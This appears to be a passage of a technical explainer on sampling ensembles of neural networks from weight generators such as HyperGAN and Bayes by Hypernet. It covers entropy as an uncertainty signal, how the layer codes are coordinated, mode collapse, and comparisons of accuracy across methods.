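# Sampling ensembles of neural networks from a weight generator, and using their entropy as a measure of uncertainty

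## What are sampled networks, and what is their disagreement meant to show?

A hypernetwork, or weight generator, is a neural network whose output is the weights of another neural network. If its input is random noise, each new draw of noise gives a different network for the same task, so one trained generator can supply any number of networks. Ratzlaff and Li (2019), in *HyperGAN*, built such a generator for small image classifiers. They compared the sampled networks' answers, expecting the networks to agree about ordinary images and disagree about images that were unlike the training data or had been altered to cause a mistake.

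A single classifier's confidence gives only a weak warning in such cases. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it mislabelled only 1.69% of the test digits. They then gave it pictures from notMNIST, a collection of letters in assorted typefaces. The network gave its top digit an average probability of 92% for the letters and 91% for random noise. It was less confident about the test digits it got wrong, at 86% on average.

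Other classifiers behave similarly. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed handwritten letters to a digit classifier, which gave its top class an average probability of 82%. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) reports that Inception-v4, a large classifier of everyday photographs, assigned seven of eleven paintings to classes such as "Coil", "Ant" or "Spider Web" with a probability above one half.

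### Where the confidence comes from

A classifier of this kind is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds offsets, applies a simple nonlinear function (often one that replaces negative numbers with zero, known as the ReLU) and hands the result to the next layer. The last layer produces one score $s_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

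$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the scores raises the top probability to 0.87. Because softmax uses the exponential function, modest changes in the scores make large changes in the probabilities, which is how Hendrycks and Gimpel explain why a classifier so rarely spreads its probability evenly over the classes. The probabilities must also add up to one over the available classes, which don't include "none of these".

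Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower a quantity called the loss. For classifiers, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Each step works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss on a small batch of images, then moves all the weights a little that way. The loss is computed only from training images, so the probabilities a digit classifier gives for a letter are a side effect of fitting digits. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warned in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that people often misread such probabilities, the softmax output, as the model's confidence.

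The top probability still carries some information. When Hendrycks and Gimpel compared a random test digit with a random notMNIST letter, the digit had the higher top probability 85% of the time. This figure is called the AUC (area under the ROC curve), where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Any scheme that uses many networks therefore has to do better than the top probability from a single network.

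### Many networks for one task

Training the same architecture twice on the same data, from two random starts, gives two different networks. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared such networks, in several sizes, after training them on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Networks from different starts reached similar accuracy, but their weights, treated as vectors, were almost at right angles to one another.

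A difference in weights proves little by itself, because swapping two units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but none of the predictions. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues this and several other such symmetries. Fort and his co-authors therefore also checked whether the predictions differed, by counting the fraction of test images on which two networks chose different labels. Networks from separate starts disagreed far more than successive snapshots of one training run did. Training is usually pictured on a landscape where position is the setting of the weights and height is the loss. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes random starts, together with a random order of the training images, as reliably leading to different low-lying basins.

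An ensemble is a set of networks for the same task whose predictions are combined. The standard version for measuring uncertainty is the deep ensemble, from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016). They train several networks (five by default) from different random starts, each on all the training data in a different random order, and average the networks' probabilities. They also offer an optional step of training on slightly altered images. An older way to make the networks differ, giving each one its own random resample of the data, made results worse in their tests; such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, going from one network to five cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%.

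When networks disagree, averaging their predictions produces a less confident prediction. Suppose one network gives a smudged figure a 95% chance of being a 4 and a 5% chance of being a 9, while another gives the reverse. Their average is 50% for each digit. If both had given 4 a 95% chance, the average would have stayed at 95%. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw both effects when they tested an ensemble trained on digits with letters from the notMNIST dataset. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1, and disagreed more on letters that resemble no digit.

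### The Bayesian reading

There is an older justification for averaging. In Bayesian statistics, one begins with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible weight settings $\theta$ before seeing any data, and updates it on the training examples $(x_n, y_n)$. The result is the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\prod_n p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta)$$

Here $D$ stands for the training data. Weight settings that explain the data well keep a high probability, and usually there are many of them. The prediction for a new input $x$ is then an average over all settings, each counted according to its posterior probability:

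$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a deep network, but one can approximate it by drawing a limited number of networks from a distribution close to the posterior and averaging their predictions.

A deep ensemble only loosely resembles such a sample. Each member is a single low point of the loss, all members count equally, and nothing ensures that random starts land in the various basins in proportion to their posterior probability. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call their method non-Bayesian. They also caution that even exact Bayesian averaging is not guaranteed to cope with data from a different source. The posterior depends on the prior as well as the training data, so a poor prior can lead to poor averaged predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

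Monte Carlo dropout, the other standard comparison, takes less compute because it needs only one training run. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, and practitioners normally stop using it once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same input through the network many times with different units missing each time, and average the results. They argue mathematically that training with dropout already fits an approximation to the posterior of a related statistical model called a deep Gaussian process.

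Networks sampled around a single trained solution seem to be less varied than networks trained separately. Fort and colleagues sampled networks by dropout and three other methods, and found that their predictions stayed close to those of the solution they started from. Training from a new random start gave a much better combination of accuracy and difference in predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues likewise found that Monte Carlo dropout remained confident about some notMNIST letters. A weight generator is an attempt to get varied networks without a full training run for each one.

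### From one generated network to a distribution

Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *HyperNetworks*, introduced the word "hypernetwork" in its present sense, though the idea is older. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 1992, in which a "slow" network learned to produce weight changes for a "fast" one. Ha and his co-authors called the network that receives the weights the main network; the more common name now is target network. Write $g_\phi$ for the hypernetwork with its own weights $\phi$, and $z$ for its input. The target network then has weights $\theta = g_\phi(z)$, and training solves

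$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f_{g_\phi(z)}(x),\, y\big)\right]$$

where $f$ is the target network and $\mathcal{L}$ the ordinary loss on its task. Training never adjusts the target network's weights directly. It works out how they should change to lower the loss, passes that information back through the hypernetwork, and changes $\phi$.

In 2016, the purpose of generating weights was to use fewer parameters. In one experiment, Ha and colleagues used a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters to produce the 12,544 weights of one layer of a digit classifier from a vector of four numbers. The classifier scored 99.24% on the test digits, against 99.28% for a conventional one. Training fixed the four numbers along with everything else, and the weights were a deterministic function of them, so the hypernetwork produced only one classifier.

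If random noise replaces the learned vector, each draw of $z$ gives a different $\theta$. The generator then defines a probability distribution over networks, and running it again draws another sample. Han and colleagues credit this step to two 2017 papers, one by Krueger and co-authors and one by Pawlowski and co-authors. *Generating Neural Networks with Neural Networks* (2018) then generated all the weights of a deep network together, using a training objective that traded accuracy against diversity. The objective has to include diversity because the loss above measures only accuracy, so a generator could minimize it by ignoring the noise and producing the same good network every time.

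HyperGAN takes its answer to that problem, and its name, from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains two networks against each other. A generator turns noise into data such as pictures of faces, a discriminator learns to tell the generated pictures from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. HyperGAN uses its discriminator to keep the layer codes spread out. These are the short random vectors from which it generates the weights of each layer. It does not use the discriminator to judge finished networks, because that would require a large stock of trained networks to serve as the real ones. The quality of the networks comes from the ordinary classification loss. Ratzlaff and Li's conference summary of *HyperGAN* claims only that the architecture "bears resemblance" to a GAN.

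### What Ratzlaff and Li claim

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the network was trained on, such as a letter given to a digit classifier. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. To a person, the altered image may look the same as the original. The attacker usually finds the change by calculating which small adjustments to the pixels would raise the network's loss most. That calculation uses the weights of a particular network, but the resulting image often fools other networks too, which is called transfer.

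The most basic claim for HyperGAN is that the layers it generates work together as a network. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so weights that work well in one network may be useless after a different first layer. HyperGAN therefore derives all of a network's layer codes from a single draw of noise. Ratzlaff and Li report that one sampled network correctly labels 98.64% of MNIST test digits with no further training, compared with 99.14% for a network they trained in the usual way.

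They also claim that entropy rises on unfamiliar data. Entropy is lowest when the averaged prediction puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads evenly over all classes. In their tests on notMNIST letters, HyperGAN had higher entropy than a deep ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout. The claim is partly about diversity, because confident networks that all make the same mistake produce low entropy, however many are sampled. A survey by Han and colleagues gives some reason to doubt HyperGAN's diversity, which is its main selling point. The survey compares hypernetworks in general with models that learn from collections of trained networks, and rates hypernetworks as lacking diversity, though this broad rating is not a test of HyperGAN.

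The remaining claim is that variety among the sampled networks limits how well adversarial examples transfer between them, because an attacker can work only against networks already drawn and the defender can always draw new ones. When Ratzlaff and Li made adversarial examples against one sampled network and tried them on 500 others, the examples fooled 50% to 70% of them. The other 30% to 50% could raise the entropy enough to reveal the attack, but they offer little protection to anyone who relies on the majority's answer.

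## How does HyperGAN make the layers of a generated network fit together?

HyperGAN's digit classifiers have three layers of weights. The first layer slides 32 filters over the image, each a 5-by-5 grid of weights, and produces one map per filter, showing where it responded. The second layer applies another 32 filters to these maps, each with a separate 5-by-5 grid for every map. The third layer turns the result into ten scores, one per digit.

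Suppose the seventh filter of the first layer responds to vertical strokes in one good network and to curves in another. In each network, the second layer's weights for that filter's output suit the feature it detects. If the two networks swapped second layers, each second layer would apply those weights to the wrong feature, and both networks would probably classify badly. A generator that drew each layer independently would risk this mismatch in every network it produced.

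Ratzlaff and Li use a mixer to help the layers fit together. The mixer is a small network that turns one draw of noise into a related set of layer codes. An example network with only two weights shows why related codes might help.

### Two weights that have to agree

Take a network with two layers and one weight in each:

$$y = a \cdot b \cdot x$$

The network has to learn $y = x$. Any weights $a$ and $b$ with $ab = 1$ will do, such as 1 and 1, or 4 and 0.25. We can measure the error by $(ab-1)^2$, the squared difference between the output and the target at $x = 1$.

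Suppose one generator produces $a$ and another produces $b$, each from its own independent noise, and the first gives $a = 1$ half the time and $a = 4$ the other half. Because the noise is independent, the second generator cannot match $b$ to the value of $a$. The single value of $b$ with the lowest average error is about 0.29, which gives $y = 0.29x$ when $a = 1$ and $y = 1.18x$ when $a = 4$. If the first generator then adjusts while $b$ stays at 0.29, the error is lowest when it always produces $a = 3.4$. The error is now zero, but both weights are constant, so every generated network is the same.

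This doesn't depend on the starting values. If $ab = 1$ always holds, then $b$ must equal $1/a$ for every $a$ that occurs. But independence means that $b$ has the same distribution whatever $a$ turns out to be, so $1/a$ can take only one value. Even modest variation has a cost. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and both average 1, the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(ab-1)^2\right] = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_a^2\sigma_b^2$$

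where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are their standard deviations. With both at 0.1, the network's output is typically wrong by about 14%. Training that rewards only accuracy will therefore shrink the variation.

Shared noise removes the conflict. If both generators receive the same number $t$, the first can output $a = t$ and the second $b = 1/t$, and the network is exactly right for every nonzero $t$. The weights can now vary as widely as $t$ does.

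However, all of these networks compute the same function, $y = x$, so they never disagree about any input. Real networks can also have different weights but compute the same function. With ReLU layers, for example, doubling the weights entering a unit (and its offset) and halving those leaving it doesn't change any prediction. *A Generative Model for Sampling High-Performance and Diverse Weights for Neural Networks* (2019) describes a hypernetwork whose training objective accounts for such trivial symmetries when measuring diversity. HyperGAN's objective does not. The mixer lets weights vary together, but some of that variation may have no effect on the network's predictions.

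### One training step

Each step starts with a vector $s$ of 256 random numbers, drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The mixer $Q$ turns $s$ into one long vector, which HyperGAN cuts into equal pieces called the layer codes, $q_1, \dots, q_N$. The digit classifier needs three codes of 128 numbers each. The CIFAR-10 classifier has five layers of weights and needs five codes of 256 numbers each.

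Each code goes to its own generator, and the generators work in parallel. Generator $G_i$ reads only $q_i$ and outputs all the weights of layer $i$. The mixer, the generators and the discriminator are all plain two-layer networks with 512 units in each layer. These are the sizes of the layers they produce:

| Target network | Layer | Length of code | Shape of the weights | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
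| MNIST | Convolution 1 | 128 | 32 × 1 × 5 × 5 | 800 |
| MNIST | Convolution 2 | 128 | 32 × 32 × 5 × 5 | 25,600 |
| MNIST | Linear | 128 | 512 × 10 | 5,120 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolution 1 | 256 | 16 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 432 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolution 2 | 256 | 32 × 16 × 3 × 3 | 4,608 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolution 3 | 256 | 32 × 64 × 3 × 3 | 18,432 |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear 1 | 256 | 256 × 128 | 32,768 |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear 2 | 256 | 128 × 10 | 1,280 |

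That makes 31,520 weights for a digit classifier and 57,520 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, all from 256 random numbers. Some other weight generators, such as normalizing flows, cannot expand noise in this way. A normalizing flow builds a complicated distribution out of invertible functions. This makes it possible to calculate the exact probability of each sample, but the functions need as many inputs as outputs. Ratzlaff and Li gave up invertibility, so HyperGAN cannot calculate these exact probabilities.

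HyperGAN then assembles the layers into a classifier and runs a small batch of training images through it. As in other hypernetworks, training uses the classification loss to update the networks that generate the weights, here the generators and the mixer. The next training step draws new noise and tests a different classifier.

Each generator receives only its own code, so coordination between layers comes from the loss and the mixer. The loss depends on the whole network. In the two-weight example, the slope of the error with respect to $b$ is $2(ab-1)a$, so the correction to the second weight depends on the first. The mixer receives corrections from every layer and can learn to produce codes that lead to compatible layers.

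A single large generator could also produce all the layers. In *Implicit Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Pawlowski, Brock and colleagues (2017) compared this design with a separate generator for each layer, using their own weight generator, Bayes by Hypernet. With separate generators, the resulting classifier mislabelled 0.73% of MNIST test digits. With a single generator that produced the weights piece by piece, using an extra input to indicate the piece, the classifier mislabelled 1.1%. They attribute the difference to the greater capacity of separate generators.

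### The objective, and why it needs no trained networks

Written out, HyperGAN's objective adds one term to the loss that the previous section gave for hypernetworks in general:

$$\min_{G,Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f_{G(Q(s))}(x),\, y\big)\right] - \beta\,\mathcal{D}$$

The first part is the average classification loss over random noise and training images. The second involves the discriminator, and the number $\beta$ sets how much it counts. Ratzlaff and Li define it as

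$$\mathcal{D} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log D(p_i) + \log\big(1 - D(q_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_i$ is a fresh random vector from a chosen Gaussian, called the prior, and $q_i$ is the code for layer $i$. $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a vector came from the prior, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the discriminator's loss. This loss is low when the discriminator can tell codes from prior samples, and about 1.39 per layer when the discriminator gives every vector a probability of one half. The discriminator trains to lower $\mathcal{D}$. Because of the minus sign, the mixer trains to raise it, which it can do only by producing codes that look like draws from the prior.

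Neither formula refers to an already trained network. HyperGAN needs only labelled images, because the classification loss can score any network the generator produces. Adversarial Posterior Distillation, a 2018 method by Wang and colleagues, instead trains a GAN on networks saved at many points during a single long training run with added noise. Ratzlaff and Li object that networks from one run are too similar to teach a generator much variety. They also found it hard to train a discriminator on the weights themselves, because there are so many of them and they lack the regular structure of an image.

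Ratzlaff and Li's derivation shows that lowering this loss brings a network's predictions closer to the process that produced the data, which is also true of ordinary training. The abstract of their conference paper makes a stronger claim, that minimizing the loss is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the generated weights and an unknown true distribution of weights. The derivation does not support this claim, because it compares distributions of data given different settings of the weights, not distributions of the weights themselves. A lower loss also does not guarantee variety, which has to come from the noise, the mixer and the discriminator.

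### Correlated codes that each look random

The mixer and the discriminator seem to have conflicting effects. Ratzlaff and Li introduced the mixer because the codes for different layers should be correlated, but their discriminator pushes the codes towards an isotropic Gaussian, in which the coordinates are all independent. If the codes jointly matched this distribution, the code for one layer would carry no information about the code for the next.

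The formula for $\mathcal{D}$ resolves this, at least as written. Although Ratzlaff and Li describe a constraint on the whole space of codes, their formula has a separate term for each layer. The discriminator receives each layer's code separately, so it can penalize a code that is always the same or one whose coordinates vary together, but not a relation between $q_1$ and $q_2$.

In the two-weight network, the mixer could send the same Gaussian number $t$ to both generators. The two codes would then be perfectly correlated, but each code alone would still follow the prior exactly, so the discriminator could not tell it from a prior sample. The generators could then output $a = e^{t}$ and $b = e^{-t}$, whose product is always 1. (Exponentials avoid the division by zero possible with $1/t$.)

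Counting dimensions leads to the same conclusion. The mixer computes the digit classifier's three codes, 384 numbers in total, from 256 noise values, so those numbers cannot all be independent, whatever the discriminator does. The constraint is stronger for CIFAR-10, where the mixer computes 1,280 numbers from 256. A single CIFAR-10 code is as long as the noise, so if it varied freely in all its dimensions, it would nearly determine the noise, and with it the other four codes.

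Ratzlaff and Li checked the mixer's output by drawing 1,000 codes for each layer of a three-layer target network. The codes were roughly Gaussian, with means between 0.01 and 0.09. Their standard deviations were 1.01, 1.20 and 0.73, so two of the three layers fit the prior only loosely. The test examined each layer separately, so it did not measure how strongly the trained mixer relates one layer's code to another's. The dimensions alone guarantee some dependence between the codes, but whether it helps the layers work together would have to be tested by experiment.

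The penalty in Bayes by Hypernet has a similar limitation. It penalizes the distance between the generated weights themselves and a standard Gaussian prior. This distance is estimated from the gaps between sampled values, separately for each weight, because that worked better in a test case than treating a whole weight matrix at once. The penalty keeps individual weights from becoming constant, but it doesn't detect relations between weights.

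### What happens without the mixer

To test the mixer, Ratzlaff and Li removed it and gave each layer's generator its own independent Gaussian code. On CIFAR-10, this version "stumbles significantly in the beginning" but ends with about the same accuracy as the full system. The networks it generates are much less varied. Ratzlaff and Li measured variety as the standard deviation of the weights within a group of 100 generated networks, divided by the size of the weights.

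We would expect this combination from the two-weight example. Generators with unrelated noise can still reach high accuracy if they learn to ignore most of it. Until then, mismatched layers would be common, which may explain the slow start. This explanation fits the curves, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

Ratzlaff and Li also report a version with neither mixer nor discriminator, which should amount to the same experiment because the discriminator has nothing to change when codes are drawn directly from a Gaussian. For this version, they report how the length of each layer's weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) varies across the generated networks. In the full system for MNIST, the standard deviation of that length was about 21% of the average for both convolutional layers. Without the two components, it fell to 5% for the first layer and under 1%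 for the second. On CIFAR-10, the lengths varied less in all five layers, relative to their averages, than those of ten separately trained networks. Length is a coarse measure, since two very different sets of filters can have the same length, but such a large drop suggests that the generators' outputs had nearly stopped depending on the noise.

The ablation compared the mixer only with independent noise for each layer, so it shows an advantage of related codes over unrelated ones. It did not test sending the same vector $s$ to every generator, which would also relate the layers without a mixer to train. Bayes by Hypernet can work that way, and Pawlowski and colleagues compared shared noise with independent noise for each layer on MNIST, using noise vectors of one number and of eight.

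| Noise in Bayes by Hypernet | Error on test digits | Average entropy on notMNIST letters, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, 1 number | 0.73% | 46% |
| Independent, 1 number | 0.56% | 52% |
| Shared, 8 numbers | 0.56% | 51% |
| Independent, 8 numbers | 0.64% | 56% |

The last column shows average entropy on a scale where the maximum is 1. Pawlowski and colleagues report uncertainty as an "AUC", meaning the area under the cumulative distribution of the entropy, not the area under the ROC curve. On this scale, the area equals one minus the average entropy, so a lower AUC means higher entropy. The averages in the table are calculated from their reported values.

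Accuracy shows no consistent pattern. Independent noise did better than shared noise with one number and worse with eight, and the largest gap is 17 digits out of 10,000. The classifier got over 99% of the digits right even in the most restricted setting, one shared number, where every network the generator can produce lies along a single curve in a space of more than 400,000 weights. Ratzlaff and Li's ablation and this experiment both show that a generator can reach good accuracy without any link between the layers' noise.

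HyperGAN and Bayes by Hypernet seem to disagree about how independent noise affects variety. It reduced the variety of HyperGAN's weights, but in Bayes by Hypernet it raised the entropy of the predictions, both on letters and on ordinary digits, where entropy rose from about 2% to 3% of the maximum. These are different measures, and the objectives also differ. When HyperGAN loses its mixer, nothing in its objective prevents the generators from producing nearly constant weights. Bayes by Hypernet penalizes constant weights directly, so some variation has to remain. If that variation is independent from layer to layer, it can't cancel out, and it reaches the predictions, like the 14% error in the two-weight network. With shared noise, the layers can compensate for each other, so the weights can vary with less effect on the predictions.

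Results for Bayes by Backprop, an older method tested in the same experiments, also fit this account. It gives each weight its own Gaussian and draws all the weights independently. Its error rate was 0.72%, slightly better than the 0.80% of a single conventional network, and its average entropy on the letters was 59% of the maximum, above every setting in the table. Of the methods Pawlowski and colleagues compared, the one with no links between weights was the most uncertain about unfamiliar images. So even if the mixer makes the weights more varied, the networks won't necessarily disagree more, and HyperGAN needs that disagreement for its warning signal.

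### How accurate the generated networks are

Ratzlaff and Li compared HyperGAN's accuracy with that of three other sampling methods, using the same target architecture and 100 networks for each. One of these methods, Multiplicative Normalizing Flows, draws most weights from independent Gaussians and uses a flow to scale them together.

| Method | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
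| HyperGAN, 1 network | 98.64% | 76.32% |
| HyperGAN, 5 networks | 98.75% | 76.84% |
| HyperGAN, 10 networks | 99.22% | 77.52% |
| HyperGAN, 100 networks | 99.31% | 77.71% |
| Adversarial Posterior Distillation | 98.61% | 75.62% |
| Multiplicative Normalizing Flows | 99.30% | 76.71% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 98.73% | 72.75% |

A single generated network mislabels 136 of the 10,000 test digits, so its layers clearly fit together, though Ratzlaff and Li's conventionally trained network mislabels 86. An ensemble needs somewhere between five and ten generated networks to beat the conventional one, and an ensemble of 100 mislabels 69.

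The gain from averaging is also evidence against the problem raised by the two-weight example, that the sampled networks might all compute the same function with different weights. If they did, averaging them would change nothing. The 2019 paper on diverse weights applies this reasoning to its own generator, taking the higher accuracy of its ensembles as a sign that the networks differ by more than trivial symmetries. By the same reasoning, HyperGAN's networks must make partly different mistakes, since averaging 100 of them halves the errors on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the gain is smaller, from 2,368 errors in 10,000 to 2,229, and most of it comes from the first ten networks.

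HyperGAN's lead over the other methods is small in some comparisons. On MNIST, it classifies only one more test digit correctly than Multiplicative Normalizing Flows. The dropout result for CIFAR-10 is probably due to the classifier's small size, which leaves it little capacity when half its units are switched off. Ratzlaff and Li warn that dropout in every layer can cause underfitting.

They also repeated the comparison with only 5,000 training examples. On MNIST, 100 HyperGAN networks scored 97.71%, just ahead of 97.52% for Multiplicative Normalizing Flows. The CIFAR-10 figures look doubtful, because removing nine tenths of the training images should lower a classifier's accuracy substantially. A single HyperGAN network scored 76.31%, almost the same as with the full training set of 50,000 images, and Multiplicative Normalizing Flows did slightly better with 5,000 images than with all 50,000.

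Ratzlaff and Li compare HyperGAN with deep ensembles, its most important rival, on uncertainty but not on accuracy. A deep ensemble is the simplest way to get several good networks whose layers fit, since each member's layers are trained together from the start. Pawlowski and colleagues did include one in their MNIST tests, with a target network more than ten times the size of HyperGAN's. The deep ensemble had an error rate of 0.49% and Monte Carlo dropout 0.47%, against 0.56% for Bayes by Hypernet with independent noise. Although those figures are for a different generator and a different network, they make it doubtful that HyperGAN's 100 networks would be more accurate than a deep ensemble. The case for HyperGAN therefore depends on how the sampled networks behave when an image is unfamiliar.

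## What keeps the generated networks from all being the same?

If accuracy were the only goal, a weight generator could do no better than to ignore its noise. Let $\theta^*$ be the setting of the target network's weights with the lowest training loss. Every network the generator produces has at least that loss, so the average over the noise does too:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\mathcal{L}(g_\phi(z))\right] \;\geq\; \mathcal{L}(\theta^*)$$

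If the generator outputs $\theta^*$ for every $z$, this becomes an equality. Sampling it a hundred times gives a hundred copies of one network, and their average prediction is exactly as overconfident as that network's prediction. This is usually called collapse, and *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* lists it as a "known failure mode" of hypernetworks.

A generator that spreads its output over many weight settings can reach the same minimum as a constant one, because large networks have many settings with about the same low loss. Ratzlaff and Li hoped for something like this. Each training step draws new noise, so they describe training as starting from many points at once, which may settle in different optima. They also concede that the codes may collapse to a single best solution.

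*A Generative Model for Sampling High-Performance and Diverse Weights for Neural Networks* (Deutsch, Nijkamp and Yang, 2019) describes a further obstacle. A generator is a continuous function, so if it can output two different good networks, it also outputs every network along some path between them. Unless the loss stays equally low along the whole path, some of those networks are worse and raise the average loss. In a test small enough to plot, the paper's generator turned one number into a point in the plane, and the objective rewarded both spread and height in a landscape with several hills. The outputs formed a curve through all the peaks, which also had to cross the low ground between them, though few of the points fell there. Without the reward for spread, the best strategy would have been to always output the top of the highest hill.

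### An entropy term for the weights

Bayesian methods get a reward for spread from their training objective. Write $r(\theta)$ for the probability density with which the generator produces the weights $\theta$. Krueger, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Hypernetworks*, train their generator to raise the right-hand side of this inequality, known as the variational lower bound:

$$\log p(D) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim r}\big[\log p(D \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta) - \log r(\theta)\big]$$

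The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from $r$ to the posterior, so raising the right-hand side brings the distribution of generated weights closer to the posterior. The first term measures how well the sampled networks fit the data, and the second measures how plausible their weights are under the prior. The third term's average is the entropy of the generated weights. Krueger and colleagues note that only this entropy encourages spread. The other two terms push the generator toward outputting the single most probable setting of the weights, whatever its noise input.

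The entropy of a single Gaussian weight with standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\ln \sigma + 1.42$. Halving $\sigma$ lowers the entropy by 0.69, whether $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.01 to 0.005. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the entropy falls without limit while the gain in accuracy from further narrowing becomes negligible, so a generator with a constant weight can never be the best one.

The difficulty is calculating $r(\theta)$. If several noise vectors lead to the same weights, the density at those weights depends on all of them. Krueger and colleagues avoid this by making the generator invertible, so each $\theta$ comes from exactly one $z$:

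$$r(\theta) = p(z)\left|\det \frac{\partial \theta}{\partial z}\right|^{-1}$$

The determinant measures how much the generator stretches the space around $z$. In one dimension, a generator that triples its input spreads the same probability over three times the length, so the density falls to a third.

An invertible generator needs as many inputs as outputs, which is impractical for a large target network. Krueger and colleagues therefore split the weights entering each unit into a direction and a length. The generator produces only the lengths, and ordinary training finds one set of directions that all the sampled networks share, so the networks have in effect the same filters at different strengths. On a one-dimensional regression problem with 50 training points, generating only the lengths gave almost the same uncertainty as generating every weight. Such a small problem is weak evidence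 about image classifiers, where the choice of filters matters much more.

The entropy term also doesn't guarantee that the networks cover the whole posterior. Krueger and colleagues warn that variational methods tend to underestimate uncertainty, because the KL divergence heavily penalizes a generator for producing weights where the posterior is low. If the posterior has separate peaks, a generator with limited flexibility may do best by covering just one, so that its networks vary only within that peak.

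### Estimating the spread from samples

Bayes by Hypernet keeps the same bound but drops the invertible generator. The last two terms of the bound together equal minus the KL divergence from the generated weights to the prior, and Pawlowski and colleagues estimate that divergence from samples:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\min_j \lVert w_i - p_j \rVert}{\min_{j \neq i} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert} + \log\frac{m}{n-1}$$

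Here $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are generated values, $p_1, \dots, p_m$ are draws from the prior, and $d$ is the number of dimensions, which is 1 because the method treats each weight separately. The numerator is the distance from a generated value to the nearest prior draw, and the denominator is the distance to the nearest other generated value. If the generated values for one weight go from 0.5 apart to 0.05 apart while staying about as far from the prior draws, the estimate rises by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. If they all coincide, the estimate becomes infinite, so this penalty also rules out a constant weight.

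Pawlowski and colleagues compute each nearest-neighbour estimate of the divergence from only five generated samples, so it is noisy. They checked it on Bayes by Backprop, where a formula gives the exact divergence. Replacing the exact value with the estimate lowered average entropy on notMNIST letters from 59% of the maximum to 54% when they treated each weight separately, and to 42% when they treated whole weight matrices. When they used a discriminator that learned to tell generated weights from draws from the prior, entropy fell to 5% of the maximum, so the networks were almost certain about letters they had never seen. Training with the discriminator also took about four times as long as with the nearest-neighbour estimate that treated each weight separately.

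That failure supports Ratzlaff and Li's decision not to use a discriminator on the weights. But they use one on the layer codes instead, which protects something different.

### Why varied codes can still give identical weights

The discriminator's term in HyperGAN's objective depends on the mixer, which produces the codes, but not on the generators, which turn the codes into weights, so the generators learn only from the classification loss.

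Even with the discriminator, collapse is still among the best solutions to HyperGAN's objective. Suppose the mixer produces perfectly Gaussian codes for every layer, but each generator ignores its code and outputs its layer of $\theta^*$. Every generated network is then the same, yet the classification loss is as low as possible and the discriminator can do no better than guess, which is the best result for the mixer.

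The discriminator prevents one kind of collapse, in which the mixer sends the same code to the generators every time. Collapse is still possible when the codes vary, but each generator would have to learn separately to ignore its input. This may slow collapse, or training may end before it happens.

Ratzlaff and Li's CIFAR-10 experiment without the discriminator fits this account. Removing the discriminator reduced the variety of the generated weights but didn't affect accuracy. They also saw variety decline as training went on, and suggest stopping once accuracy has levelled off. We would expect this decline if the classification loss keeps moving the generators towards a narrow set of networks and nothing acts directly on the weights to counter it.

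The hypernetwork in *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* takes an encoding of the available input features, rather than random noise, as its input. Collapse can occur because different sets of features get the same encoding or because different encodings produce the same weights. The training objective addresses these causes separately by rewarding variance in both the encodings and the weights, with a small coefficient of 0.01. This takes little compute, but it rewards the average variance over all the weights, so large variation in a few weights could make up for a lack of variation in the rest. An entropy term is stricter because it falls without limit if even one weight becomes constant.

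### Does the classification loss match a distribution of weights?

If the classification loss matched the generated weights to a true distribution of weights, as Ratzlaff and Li claim, it would prevent collapse by itself whenever that distribution is spread out.

Their derivation starts from data that a network with true weights $\theta$ would produce, and compares it with data from a network with generated weights $\theta_G$:

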